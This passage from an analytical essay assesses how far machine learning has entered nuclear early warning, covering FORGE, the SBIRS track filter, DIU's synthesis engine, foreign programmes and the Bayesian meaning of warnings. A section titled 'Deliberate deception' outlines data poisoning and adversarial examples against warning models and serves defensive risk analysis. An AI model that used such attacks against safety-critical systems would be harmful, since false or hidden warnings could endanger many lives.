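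Another method uses a high-resolution range profile, which records how strongly different parts of an object reflect the radar signal along the line of sight. A cone-shaped warhead might produce one peak for its tip and another for its base, and the distance between them gives a rough estimate of its length.

Researchers outside the military have few radar recordings of real warheads, so they often simulate them. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) combines classifications from several radars, using simulated echoes. *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent for Axial Dimension Estimation of Conical Targets* (2025) also uses simulated echoes, generated from models of the target's orbit and radar reflections. Good simulations can get the physics largely right and still leave out the clutter and equipment faults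 of a working radar. If the same simulator produces both the training data and the test data, a model may also score well by learning the simulator's quirks.

Noise alone can greatly reduce the accuracy of machine learning on radar data. In *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) report more than 93 percent accuracy when the signal was about 32 times as strong as the noise. When it was only about three times as strong, accuracy fell to 80 percent, so the share of errors roughly tripled. They compare the lower noise level to light rain or fog and the higher one to heavy rain or snow. Their main datasets, MSTAR and CVDomes, contain ground vehicles rather than warheads, and CVDomes is simulated. The percentages therefore do not apply to missile warning, but accuracy there would probably also fall in poor conditions.

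Early in a missile's flight, while the motor burns, a radar may also get only 10 to 20 measurements, which makes it difficult to detect and classify the target, according to *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* (2022).

The nearest radar equivalent to Northrop's filter is a project for the Missile Defense Agency to stop harmless objects from distracting missile-defence radars. According to the award summary on Inknowvation, a site that lists government research awards, the contractor TSC had built prototype machine-learning software by December 2020. It had shown that the approach was feasible on a stand-in for the real problem, and planned to validate it on measured data and better simulations. That is an early stage of development, well short of Northrop's test on archived tracks.

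In nearly all this research, as in Northrop's test, the people who built a model also reported how well it worked. This is normal in engineering and doesn't suggest dishonesty, but developers tend to choose data and comparisons that suit their method. Academic researchers at least describe their methods in enough detail for others to find weaknesses, and those who use shared datasets let others repeat the test. An independent test of a missile-warning filter would need the military's cooperation, and its results might well be secret.

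### From tracks to attacks

Machine learning could also help detect failures in the warning system itself. A model could learn what normal data from a satellite or a warning computer look like and alert engineers when something changes. It might catch a problem like the faulty chip of 1980. But Hruby and Miller point out that, while data exist on the heat and other signatures of missile launches, there are few on failures of early-warning systems, so engineers would have to simulate them carefully. Passing a test on simulated failures would show only that the model recognises faults its designers had thought of, which are probably easier to guard against anyway.

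The evidence is therefore strongest for filtering. Northrop's result makes it quite likely that a learned model can remove most false tracks from familiar kinds of SBIRS data while keeping nearly all the missile tracks. It does not show that the model would keep the track of an unfamiliar missile, or that crews would make better decisions using the model.

None of these results concerns assessing an attack, for which engineers have no archive of real cases. Good filtering also does not prevent some of the mistakes that matter most in assessment. A learned filter that checked the simulated missiles of the 1979 false alarm for speed, altitude and motion would probably have passed them all.

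## How far has integration already gone?

A filter can do well in a test without ever reaching a warning crew, so the extent of integration depends on what governments have put into service. Public evidence of this comes in four grades. Officials may say they are interested in machine learning. An agency may publish a solicitation, which invites companies to propose a product. A contractor may build a prototype, as Northrop Grumman did with its filter for SBIRS tracks. Finally, the unit that will use the software may formally accept it for operations.

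The prediction that machine learning will be integrated comes true only if software containing a learned model is accepted for operational use. The table gives the most advanced American example at each stage of early warning as of late 2026.

| Stage | Most advanced public example | Status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering tracks | FORGE's processing software, at a warning squadron in Colorado | Operational acceptance, September 2025 | Only the contractor mentions machine learning |
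| Combining sensors | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Solicitation, September 2026 | No stated connection with nuclear warning |
| Assessing an attack | Decision-support tools for senior leaders | In development, according to STRATCOM in 2024 | The tools may not use warning data at all |
| Predicting an attack before launch | Forecasting software from the company Rhombus Power | Air Force contract | No known role in nuclear warning |

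### FORGE enters service

FORGE is the Space Force's replacement for the ground software that turns satellite data into missile reports. Space Systems Command, which buys it, describes four parts. The FORGE Framework, which the Space Force developed with Raytheon, is the common platform on which the other programs run. FORGE Processing, which comes from the contractor SciTec, is a set of applications that analyse the infrared data. The other two parts are a command-and-control system and the ground stations that relay the data. A machine-learning filter would most naturally belong in FORGE Processing.

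Space Systems Command confirms that FORGE is modular, which should make a learned filter fairly easy to add. The government owns the architecture, which accepts commercial and open-source software from many suppliers.

The Space Force also bought FORGE in an unusual way, holding prototype competitions for separate components instead of ordering a whole system from one company, according to *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025), an article based on a statement by SciTec. SciTec won the main processing work in August 2022 after a 12-month competition, and the work on applications for particular sensors in March 2023 after a nine-month contest. In 2025 it received a contract to complete the Framework. Officials could thus compare working software before they chose a supplier, although the scores are not public.

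The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the FORGE hardware in April 2024. On 23 September 2025 it accepted a second delivery, which put SciTec's processing software on that hardware and into daily use. According to Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, FORGE will process data from SBIRS and from the newer satellites in geosynchronous, polar, medium and low orbits.

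Both commands say that the new software performs better. Space Operations Command credits it with more accuracy "at a faster cadence" and stronger cyber defence. The FORGE programme manager at Space Systems Command mentions improved sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection of threats. Neither announcement mentions AI or machine learning. Space Operations Command comes closest when it says that the software's "containerized format is more automated with OPIR sensors". A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so the remark is probably about how the software connects to the sensors, and it would be equally true of software that used hand-written rules.

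SciTec is much more explicit. Matt McHugh, its senior technical adviser on FORGE, said the company was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack" (at every layer of the software). He said this, together with new image processing and signal detection, was "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system", so that crews could detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. In October 2026 the company said it uses machine learning on data "across all orbits".

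The accepted software probably contains some machine learning. The government owns the software and can inspect it, so SciTec would be taking a foolish risk if it invented a feature in public. SciTec does have an obvious interest in sounding advanced, since it had announced on 6 October 2025 that Firefly Aerospace was going to buy it, and it still had four major FORGE deliveries to make over the next 24 months. How much machine learning the software contains is unclear, because McHugh credits the gain in sensitivity to several techniques at once, and some image processing and signal detection relies on decades-old mathematics.

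The Space Force's silence is harder to interpret. The service named machine learning when it publicised Northrop's filter in 2023, so it does not treat the whole subject as secret. Its press officers may have thought cyber defence made a better story, or the learned parts of FORGE may be small.

It also matters which jobs the models do. A model that finds dim hot spots in the raw images would show crews tracks they would otherwise never see. Its typical mistake would be an extra false track, whereas a model that discards tracks could hide a real missile. McHugh's remarks about sensitivity and stealthy threats fit the first kind of model better, which would be reassuring if the models do nothing else.

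It is also unclear whether FORGE contributes to warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, because the announcements do not distinguish this from warning to forces abroad. The 11th squadron was the first unit in Space Operations Command to use FORGE, so the command's other warning units were presumably still using older software at that point. Space Operations Command says the squadron provides warning to "the downrange warfighter", which sounds more like troops in a war theatre than the president. Space Systems Command lists missile defence, battlefield awareness and technical intelligence as other uses, and has given an intelligence squadron its own FORGE workstation. Commanders abroad may therefore have received FORGE's output well before it had any influence on the confidence rating at NORAD.

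For filtering, the prediction requires a learned model that sorts live tracks in the ground software that warning crews use. FORGE is that software and a crew is using it, but only its seller, SciTec, has publicly confirmed that it includes machine learning, and SciTec has not described a model that sorts tracks. It is more likely than not that learned software already works somewhere between the raw infrared image and the crew's screen. If SciTec keeps to its schedule, it will finish the remaining deliveries by about October 2027. That would give the Space Force five years to extend FORGE to strategic warning, or to say what is in it, before the 2032 deadline.

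Other commentary on early warning is vaguer. Agahi (2026), writing in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* 14 months after the squadron accepted FORGE, says existing systems detect and track launches with "semi-automated technologies" and treats AI as a possible improvement. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the National Security Council, is closer to SciTec's account. Its introductory summary describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning, but this is a single line that names no system, so it adds little to what SciTec says.

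### A solicitation for a "synthesis engine"

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, was asking companies to propose AI software that would combine many sources of data on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* says that this information is scattered, and that existing tools are poor at distinguishing objects that are close together and at keeping their models of enemy weapons up to date.

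The inputs would include live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. New data must be available to users within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. The software would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but must cope with bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times as much. During such a burst, about 400 megabytes would arrive every five seconds. No analyst could review that much data in that time, so people would depend on the software to select what they see.

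The results would include alerts with confidence scores, such as the hypothetical "two objects, 85% likely to be from the same missile". DIU also wants the software to show how it reached its results and where its data came from, and it expects companies to document their models and training data so that the government can test them. It will favour bidders who can use synthetic data to examine future threats, perhaps because there are few real examples.

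DIU also hopes to use the project to uncover "predictive threat behaviors far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", and to attribute events to particular actors or weapons. The same product could therefore combine sensor data, identify who was responsible and forecast what they would do next, jobs that early warning has traditionally kept separate. The predictive aim is in some tension with the demand for transparent reasoning, because if a pattern is beyond human analysis, an analyst may be able to read the explanation without being able to judge whether it is right.

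The alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In an automated workflow, the software passes its result directly to another machine. DIU wants fast machine-to-machine connections to drive automated command and control. DIU does not specify which workflow would apply to which decision, so users of the product would choose.

The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons, nuclear command or early warning, so nothing in it ties the project to NC3. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it as a missile-defence project, for operators who must decide quickly when to fire scarce interceptors such as Patriot missiles. The interest in closely spaced objects also suggests missile defence, because officers need to separate warheads from decoys mainly when they want to shoot the warheads down. The engine would also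 suit Golden Dome, the planned homeland missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command-and-control system.

A connection could still develop later. The engine would use satellite and radar data of the kind that nuclear warning depends on, and it has to work with existing command systems. DIU also requires staff with clearance for the most sensitive intelligence, but this requirement is common in military space projects and doesn't indicate whether the engine would have a nuclear use.

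For now, the project is evidence only that the Pentagon wants to use machine learning to combine sensor data. Proposals were due on 24 September 2026. DIU then asks selected companies for a fuller pitch and may pay for a prototype. The later steps could be quick, since a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition. Any part of the Pentagon could use that contract, so STRATCOM or NORAD could buy the product even though DIU did not commission it for them.

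### What nuclear commanders ask for

Officials who work on nuclear command often discuss AI, but seldom for missile warning. At a 2025 panel reported by The War Zone, Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning for the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3 and that without it "we're going to lose". His main example was using AI to find the fastest secure route for an order from the president to a bomber or missile crew if other routes were damaged or compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command wanted AI to predict equipment failures, plan upgrades and spot trends in cyberattacks.

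General Cotton was interested in using AI for planning. In October 2024, while head of STRATCOM, he said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time. A month later he said that if a president asked for a new option, he would like to answer in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted help with intelligence products and with tracking the status of his own forces, and complained that terabytes of data would otherwise "hit the floor".

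A saving of hours would be far larger than anything possible in early warning, where even an instant model could save only about three minutes. It would also come from a different part of NC3. A tool that drafts strike options could be very useful to STRATCOM without processing any infrared tracks.

Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, director of STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center, came closer to discussing early warning. She told Inside Defense that the centre aimed to use machine learning to exchange information more efficiently between decision-makers, forces and weapons, but that algorithms would not make decisions or carry out the nuclear mission. Her example began with "many different sensor systems", which suggests she had combining sensors in mind. Warning sensors would be an obvious case, but this is still a statement of interest. The article is undated, so it may describe an early plan.

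Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has been no more specific. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that in Omaha in August 2026 he listed the modernisation of nuclear command and the integration of AI and autonomous systems as separate things the Pentagon was doing at the same time, which does not show that AI is going into nuclear command. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* describes another speech from that month, in which he said AI "already is" present in conflict and warned that adversaries could use it to speed up targeting and cyberattacks, leaving commanders less time to decide. That threat gives STRATCOM a motive for faster warning, but Correll did not announce a programme to develop it.

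Scharre and Depp (2026) concluded that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. War on the Rocks had asked them in June 2026 to revisit AI and nuclear stability, which they had written about in 2024. They found that the Pentagon was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in the recent operations against Iran. Some nuclear work continued, such as cybersecurity for NC3.

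This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Pentagon is hurrying to put machine learning into nuclear warning, but it is consistent with SciTec's claim about FORGE. The Space Force set up FORGE to get new ground software, not as a nuclear AI project, and SciTec, which won the competition, says it built machine learning into its product. Reiner and Wehsener predicted something like this when they argued that contractors would integrate whatever technology they could. Contractors can do this even while nuclear AI is near the bottom of the Pentagon's priorities, possibly without any senior official ever deciding for or against it.

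Machine learning is much less likely to enter attack assessment by the same route. A contractor can improve how software detects hot spots as part of an ordinary delivery, but an assessment tool would change what officers at NORAD and STRATCOM do in the first minutes of an alarm, and they would have to agree to it. None of the officials quoted here has asked for a learned model to rate the likelihood that an attack is real.

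### Software that forecasts launches

Forecasting software is on the market, but its connection with nuclear warning is uncertain. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the Pentagon is increasingly using AI to predict launches as part of a "left of launch" strategy, which means stopping a missile before it takes off, by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. This strategy requires some forecast of when and where the enemy will fire.

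The article's main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. A trade magazine reported in 2024 that the company also tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, advises the company and claims it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security agencies did.

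The New Republic reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That leaves about 19 wrong predictions a day. The accuracy rate means very little unless we know what the predictions were about. A program that forecast "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every day since 10 August 1945 would have a perfect record but be useless as a warning. A system that was wrong about a fifth of ordinary military movements could still help an analyst decide which base to watch more closely.

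Rhombus also says that it helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like preparation for nuclear use but was not. If the account is accurate, it shows how a forecast could prevent a mistake. But it comes from the company, and it does not establish what officials would have concluded without the software.

The Air Force has bought AI that its maker promotes for forecasting military events. There is no public evidence that a warning centre receives these forecasts, or that staff regularly brief leaders on a model's estimate of whether a nuclear attack is imminent. The prediction requires such briefings at this stage. The New Republic argues that AI of this kind is now coming to the nuclear arsenal and may soon make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces easier, but this is a forecast inferred from contracts, government documents and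 commanders' statements.

### Russia and China

Evidence about other countries is much thinner. The most systematic comparison is *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Its material on China, France, Russia and Britain comes from literature surveys by non-governmental experts, and Saltini reviewed the American sources separately. She separates official positions from expert opinion, as the table does for early warning.

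| Country | Official sources | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Tactical warning and attack assessment need improvement | AI could make warning faster and more precise |
| Russia | None listed | AI could detect threats quickly and predict damage |
| China | Strategic early warning needs improvement | AI could collect and analyse data and identify threats |
| France | AI could process information and improve early warning | AI could help to detect threats early |
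| United Kingdom | None listed | AI could analyse data, make predictions and detect threats |

Nearly all of this is about what AI could do. Saltini's table on the uses of AI includes official American and Chinese entries, but these call for better warning without mentioning AI as the means. She also writes that nuclear-armed states "have already integrated AI" into NC3, but she is referring to systems such as the rule-based software of the Cold War, which have little in common with today's dominant models and do not count as machine learning.

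Russia has replaced many of its Soviet warning radars with newer Voronezh radars and is rebuilding its satellite coverage with Tundra satellites. According to Saltini, Russian analysts consider AI particularly valuable for processing radar data, where they think a malfunction would do comparatively little harm. They also expect it to recognise targets that older algorithms handle badly. Other analysts worry that even limited uses could make a crisis less stable. Russia itself has disclosed no details of what its warning centres use.

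Russia is also the usual example of nuclear automation because of Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack and tried to contact the leadership. If it could not, it automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer. This requires sensors and a few fixed conditions, but no learning from data. It also deals with launch authority, after the warning has either reached the leaders or failed to. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that Russia might automate launches further to make its threats more believable. Perimeter shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of its nuclear command, which makes machine learning in Russian early warning somewhat more plausible, but it is not evidence that any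 exists.

China has a stronger reason to expand its warning system, because its forces are growing. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to rise from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Its policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but Saltini cites analysts and governments who suspect China of moving towards launch on warning. Launching on warning would require much faster and more reliable detection than absorbing an attack and retaliating later. China is building its own warning satellites and radars, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping it create a missile-warning system.

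Chinese experts are interested in AI for warning but cautious about relying on it. Saltini reports that some consider the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions and worry about tampered data and shorter decision times. The review by Li, Zhang and colleagues shows that Chinese engineers publish a great deal on recognising warheads with radar. Some of that work could be useful in a warning system, but most of it deals with a problem that matters more for missile defence, and published research comes before even a prototype.

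The most recent outside assessment is from Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites her February 2026 article, which said that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into "nuclear and nuclear-related systems". Nuclear-related systems could include conventional missiles, submarines and surveillance, so she could be right even if neither country had machine learning in early warning. The Straits Times also quotes China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who said of strikes in the war with Iran that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

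China's warning system has newer hardware, which should make machine-learning software easier to install than in a network full of analogue equipment. But China has operated warning satellites for a much shorter time than the United States, so it probably has fewer recordings to train a model on. It may well be testing machine learning for missile warning, but no public evidence shows that crews depend on it.

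### Britain and France

Britain has a large warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire and relies on American satellites for infrared data. Its official documents describe AI as useful for combining data and identifying objects but, according to Saltini, do not explicitly link it with nuclear weapons. Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea and has no missiles in silos, so it has less need than the United States to act within minutes of a warning.

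Machine learning may nevertheless affect the warnings Britain receives without Britain deciding to use it. Space Operations Command says that Mission Delta 4, which includes the 11th squadron, provides strategic and theatre warning to the United States and its "International Partners". If a learned model at Buckley helps to produce those reports, any allied government that receives them already depends on it. The ally might not know, because the model would have run before the report left Colorado. This is an inference from how the data are shared, but it applies to every country that receives American warning reports.

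France is more independent and has less early-warning equipment. It tested two small infrared satellites, called Spirale, from 2009 to 2011, but did not follow them with an operational constellation. Its nuclear weapons are on submarines and aircraft, and its strategy emphasises retaliation that an enemy cannot prevent.

In Saltini's comparison, France is the only one of the five countries whose official sources explicitly say that AI could improve early warning. But she notes that French officials avoid discussing AI and nuclear weapons together, because they regard the technology as too immature and because France has a tradition of conservative debate about deterrence. The references to early warning may therefore concern military warning in general. French planning also covers "operational continuity without AI" in extreme situations, and France's main worry is that other nuclear powers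 will rely on AI too much. None of this suggests that France has machine learning in a nuclear warning system or is rushing to adopt it.

### India and Pakistan

Nearly everything about India and Pakistan has to be inferred from geography and the size of their systems. India has developed long-range radars as part of its missile-defence programme, but neither country is known to operate missile-warning satellites.

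Time is the main constraint. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 km apart. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path covers a distance *R* in √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For this distance, that is about 375 seconds, or just over six minutes. In Blair's American timeline, the STRATCOM commander has not begun to brief the president by then.

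Such a short flight could make automation attractive, because human discussion would take up a larger share of the time. It could equally lead both governments to conclude that warning is of little use for deciding whether to retaliate, and that they should concentrate on weapons that would survive an attack. Without warning satellites, neither country would have an archive of infrared tracks like the one behind Northrop's filter. A learned model for radar data would be easier to build, particularly for India, which could train it on its own missile tests. The first useful models in South Asia might well be for forecasting instead, because satellite images of bases and launchers are commercially available and signs of preparation can appear days before a launch.

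## Is machine learning reliable enough for a warning of nuclear attack?

How reliable a warning system has to be depends on what its owner would do with a warning. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) models the American system under four policies, ranging from launch on warning to "launch on impact". For each policy, it calculates the chance of an accidental nuclear strike and the chance of being unable to respond to a real attack. A program reliable enough for a state that intends to wait may be much too unreliable for one that might fire within minutes.

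The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, so its early-warning systems need to meet the higher standard. Most technical objections to machine learning concern the training data, and they are much stronger for some early-warning tasks than for others.

### No attack to learn from

No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no recordings of one. Saltini argues that a deep-learning model for nuclear warning would therefore have to learn largely from synthetic data, which software generates to stand in for real measurements.

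Even without data from a real nuclear attack, engineers could imitate a large salvo by overlaying recordings of 300 real launches, because a rocket motor burns in the same way whatever the missile carries. But the recordings would lack the other conditions of a real attack, which might include jamming, damaged satellites and nuclear explosions. An enemy may also fly its missiles differently in a war than in tests.

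The objection is much stronger for attack assessment, because a model would need examples of how governments behave before and during a nuclear attack. Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, expects developers to use records of war games instead. Falcone, a US Navy lieutenant who favours careful adoption, points out that these records could mislead a model. Players may decide differently when no lives are at stake, Americans who play the enemy may not think like Chinese or Russian leaders, and the president's role is usually played by someone else. In 26 strategic games from the Cold War, players used nuclear weapons twice, whereas no president has used them since 1945. A model trained only on those games would estimate the chance of nuclear use at nearly 8 percent per game.

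War-game organisers' expectations can also distort the record. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game set in the Middle East, the general who commanded the enemy side defeated the American forces with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and scripted most of the second round so that the United States would win. A model trained on that round would learn patterns of enemy behaviour that the organisers had largely scripted.

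The lack of data on real nuclear attacks is less of a problem for training the newest general-purpose models. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, credits large language models with an exceptional ability to generalise across tasks, so one of them might assess an attack sensibly without having learned from any. But engineers would still lack the data to test how often such a model recognises a real attack, though they could check it against exercises and past false alarms. Nobody has tested the present rules and crews on a real attack either. Their advantage is that an engineer can read the rules beforehand and ask the officers how they would judge a particular case.

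### What simulations leave out

A simulator has to simplify the physics, and a model trained on its images may learn the resulting quirks instead of the object it is supposed to recognise. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) explains that rendered images differ from those of real heat-sensing cameras in the spread of heat, the compression of bright and dark areas, and sensor noise.

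Radar images of military vehicles provide the best measurements of how well classifiers trained on simulated images work on real ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews several such tests, in which accuracy ranged from 55 to almost 95 percent. The results near 95 percent required either real measurements to refine the simulated images, or a dataset whose makers had matched the simulated vehicles closely to the real ones.

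*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows how much that matching matters. The researchers stopped aligning the targets exactly and used test images in which two of the ten vehicle types no longer matched the computer models behind the training data. The best accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 49 percent, then recovered to 66 percent when they also varied the vehicles' positions during training. They still considered this test unrealistically easy. An engineer who simulates a foreign warhead may have to estimate its shape and materials, which is closer to the harder test.

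Better simulation can recover much of the loss. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used two simulators that simplify the physics differently, and expected the errors of each to offset those of the other. One searches for a few standard kinds of reflection and calculates each with a formula, while the other traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle. Models trained on both reached almost 88 percent accuracy on real images, even though the vehicle designs came from the internet. That is an impressive research result, but one wrong answer in eight would be far too many for an attack assessment. A filter for infrared tracks mostly avoids the problem, since engineers can train it on real recordings, as Northrop Grumman did.

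### Unfamiliar inputs

Real recordings do not help with something that has never happened. A model that can only label a track "missile" or "not a missile" has to choose one even for an object unlike anything in its training data, and it may assign that label high confidence. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift.

In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find small, dim targets in one collection of infrared images and tested them on others. One detector found about 96 percent of the targets in one unfamiliar collection but only 73 percent in another. Its developers could not have predicted the second result from the first.

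Written rules do not solve this problem. In the same tests, most of the older, hand-designed methods did worse than the learned detectors. In one collection, a hand-designed method found 81 percent of the targets, about as many as a learned detector, but its false-alarm rate was roughly eleven times as high. The existing software would therefore not necessarily cope better with a new missile.

A developer could add a check that flags any track unlike the training data and sends it to the crew. This would work well for an occasional odd track on a quiet day. In a nuclear attack, though, the check might flag almost every track, and the crew would have to work without the model when they were busiest.

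### Deliberate deception

An adversary might create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Falcone distinguishes data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a trained model. In one experiment he cites, an image-recognition system labelled what looked like static as a lion, with 99.99 percent confidence. He also quotes a 2019 judgement that no known method could completely protect algorithms against such attacks.

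Laboratory attacks on machine learning probably overstate the danger to missile warning. A researcher can adjust every pixel of an image and try again until the model fails. An adversary would have to produce a physical effect that a distant satellite recorded in the right way, and could not easily test it against secret software. Tampering with the training data would also be harder, because a military archive of sensor recordings is less exposed than data from the internet. Saltini warns that a single tampered data point can compromise a system, though one bad example among 100,000 would usually have little effect on a simple filter.

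An adversary would also need a reason to deceive the system. A state that faked its own nuclear attack would invite retaliation. It has a better reason to hide a real attack, but hiding a few missiles would gain it little and hiding hundreds would be very difficult. A third party that wants to start a war between two other states is more worrying. Adversaries can also fool systems that use written rules, as the long history of decoys shows. Adding a learned model alongside those rules would therefore give an adversary more to overcome, while replacing them would only change what it has to fool.

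### Reasons that nobody can read in time

The main objection to opaque models is that an officer has only a few minutes to decide whether to trust a result. According to Saltini, models generally become harder to interpret as they perform better, and no technique yet makes a large, complex model interpretable without reducing its performance.

This applies mainly to models with billions of adjustable numbers. A filter that examines dozens of features of a track can be much smaller, and its designers could display the features that most affected the result. The crew also doesn't need an explanation if it can check the result directly, by looking at the track or waiting for radar. When the crew has three minutes to rate a threat, a second sensor is likely to be more useful than an explanation of the first result.

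An assessment of a whole attack is different because nothing as simple as a track can confirm it. If a model's output were "high confidence: attack", the president might reasonably ask why, and an officer who could cite only the model would have no good answer. Showing the evidence the model used would help, but the officer would still have to judge whether the model had weighted it properly.

Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information before them. An intelligence report might rely on a model in a conventional system that nobody considers part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and an error there could spread through other systems. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would let officers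 know which results to question, though it would not make the model easier to interpret.

### What a report means in calm and in crisis

As with filtered tracks, most reports of an attack will be false if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in ten million, and that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years.

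In ten billion such hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would report 990. There would also be about 10,000 false reports. So only 990 of 10,990 reports, or 9 percent, would be real. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-report rate and *p* the chance of an attack before any report (the prior), then

chance that a report is real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

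By Bayes' theorem, if a crisis raises the prior probability of attack to one in 100,000 per hour, or about 0.7 percent a month, the same report from the same equipment means a 91 percent chance of attack.

| Situation | Prior chance of attack per hour | False reports per hour | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Rising tension | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 50% |
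| Crisis | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 91% |
| Crisis that also multiplies false reports by 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Calm, after a model removes 90% of false reports | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 50% |

The meaning of a report therefore depends on political context, which better analysis of infrared data cannot supply. That context is also uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them. Two sensible analysts could easily disagree about the prior by a factor of ten, which in the table is the difference between 9 and 50 percent.

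American procedures have long taken context into account. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Signs of attack from any two of these justified high confidence. In a severe crisis, the intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one sensor was enough. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. These rules date from the Cold War and may have changed.

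Such a rule makes sense if a crisis raises only the prior probability of an attack. But a crisis can also bring more test launches, conventional missile fire and interference, all of which could produce more false reports. If false reports become a hundred times as common, a report is no more likely to be true than it was in calm times.

The false-report rate in the table is also optimistic. According to Barrett and colleagues, the United States held two threat assessment conferences, the stage after routine conferences, in some years between 1977 and 1983. None involved a real attack. If false reports reached this stage twice a year, a report that reached it would mean only about a 4 percent chance of attack, even at the crisis prior. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, if the superpowers had adopted launch on warning, a false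 alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Their estimate depends on that policy assumption and on data from old equipment, but it supports the concern that false alarms and crises can coincide.

The best argument for machine learning is that it might reduce false reports. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better. In the calm example, removing 90 percent of false reports raises the chance that a report is real from 9 to 50 percent, while raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly changes that chance. The Space Force says Northrop's filter cuts false tracks by 80 percent, but crews would have discarded most of those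 tracks anyway, so the cut in false alarms could be much smaller.

A learned model's output can also depend on a hidden prior. If half its training examples are attacks, that prior is 50%. An output of "99% attack" then means the evidence is 99 times as likely in an attack as otherwise. With a prior of one in ten million instead, the probability of an attack is only about one in 100,000. Engineers can correct for this if they know the training mix and agree on a prior, or they can make the model report only the strength of the evidence and leave officers to judge how likely an attack is.

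That division of work fails if the model also reads intelligence reports. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) observe in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* that the signals an analyst relies on may be independent or correlated. If a crisis has raised the model's odds of an attack a hundredfold, and officers raise them another hundredfold because they know about the same crisis, the probability goes from 91 to 99.9 percent without any new evidence.

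### When both sensors share a fault

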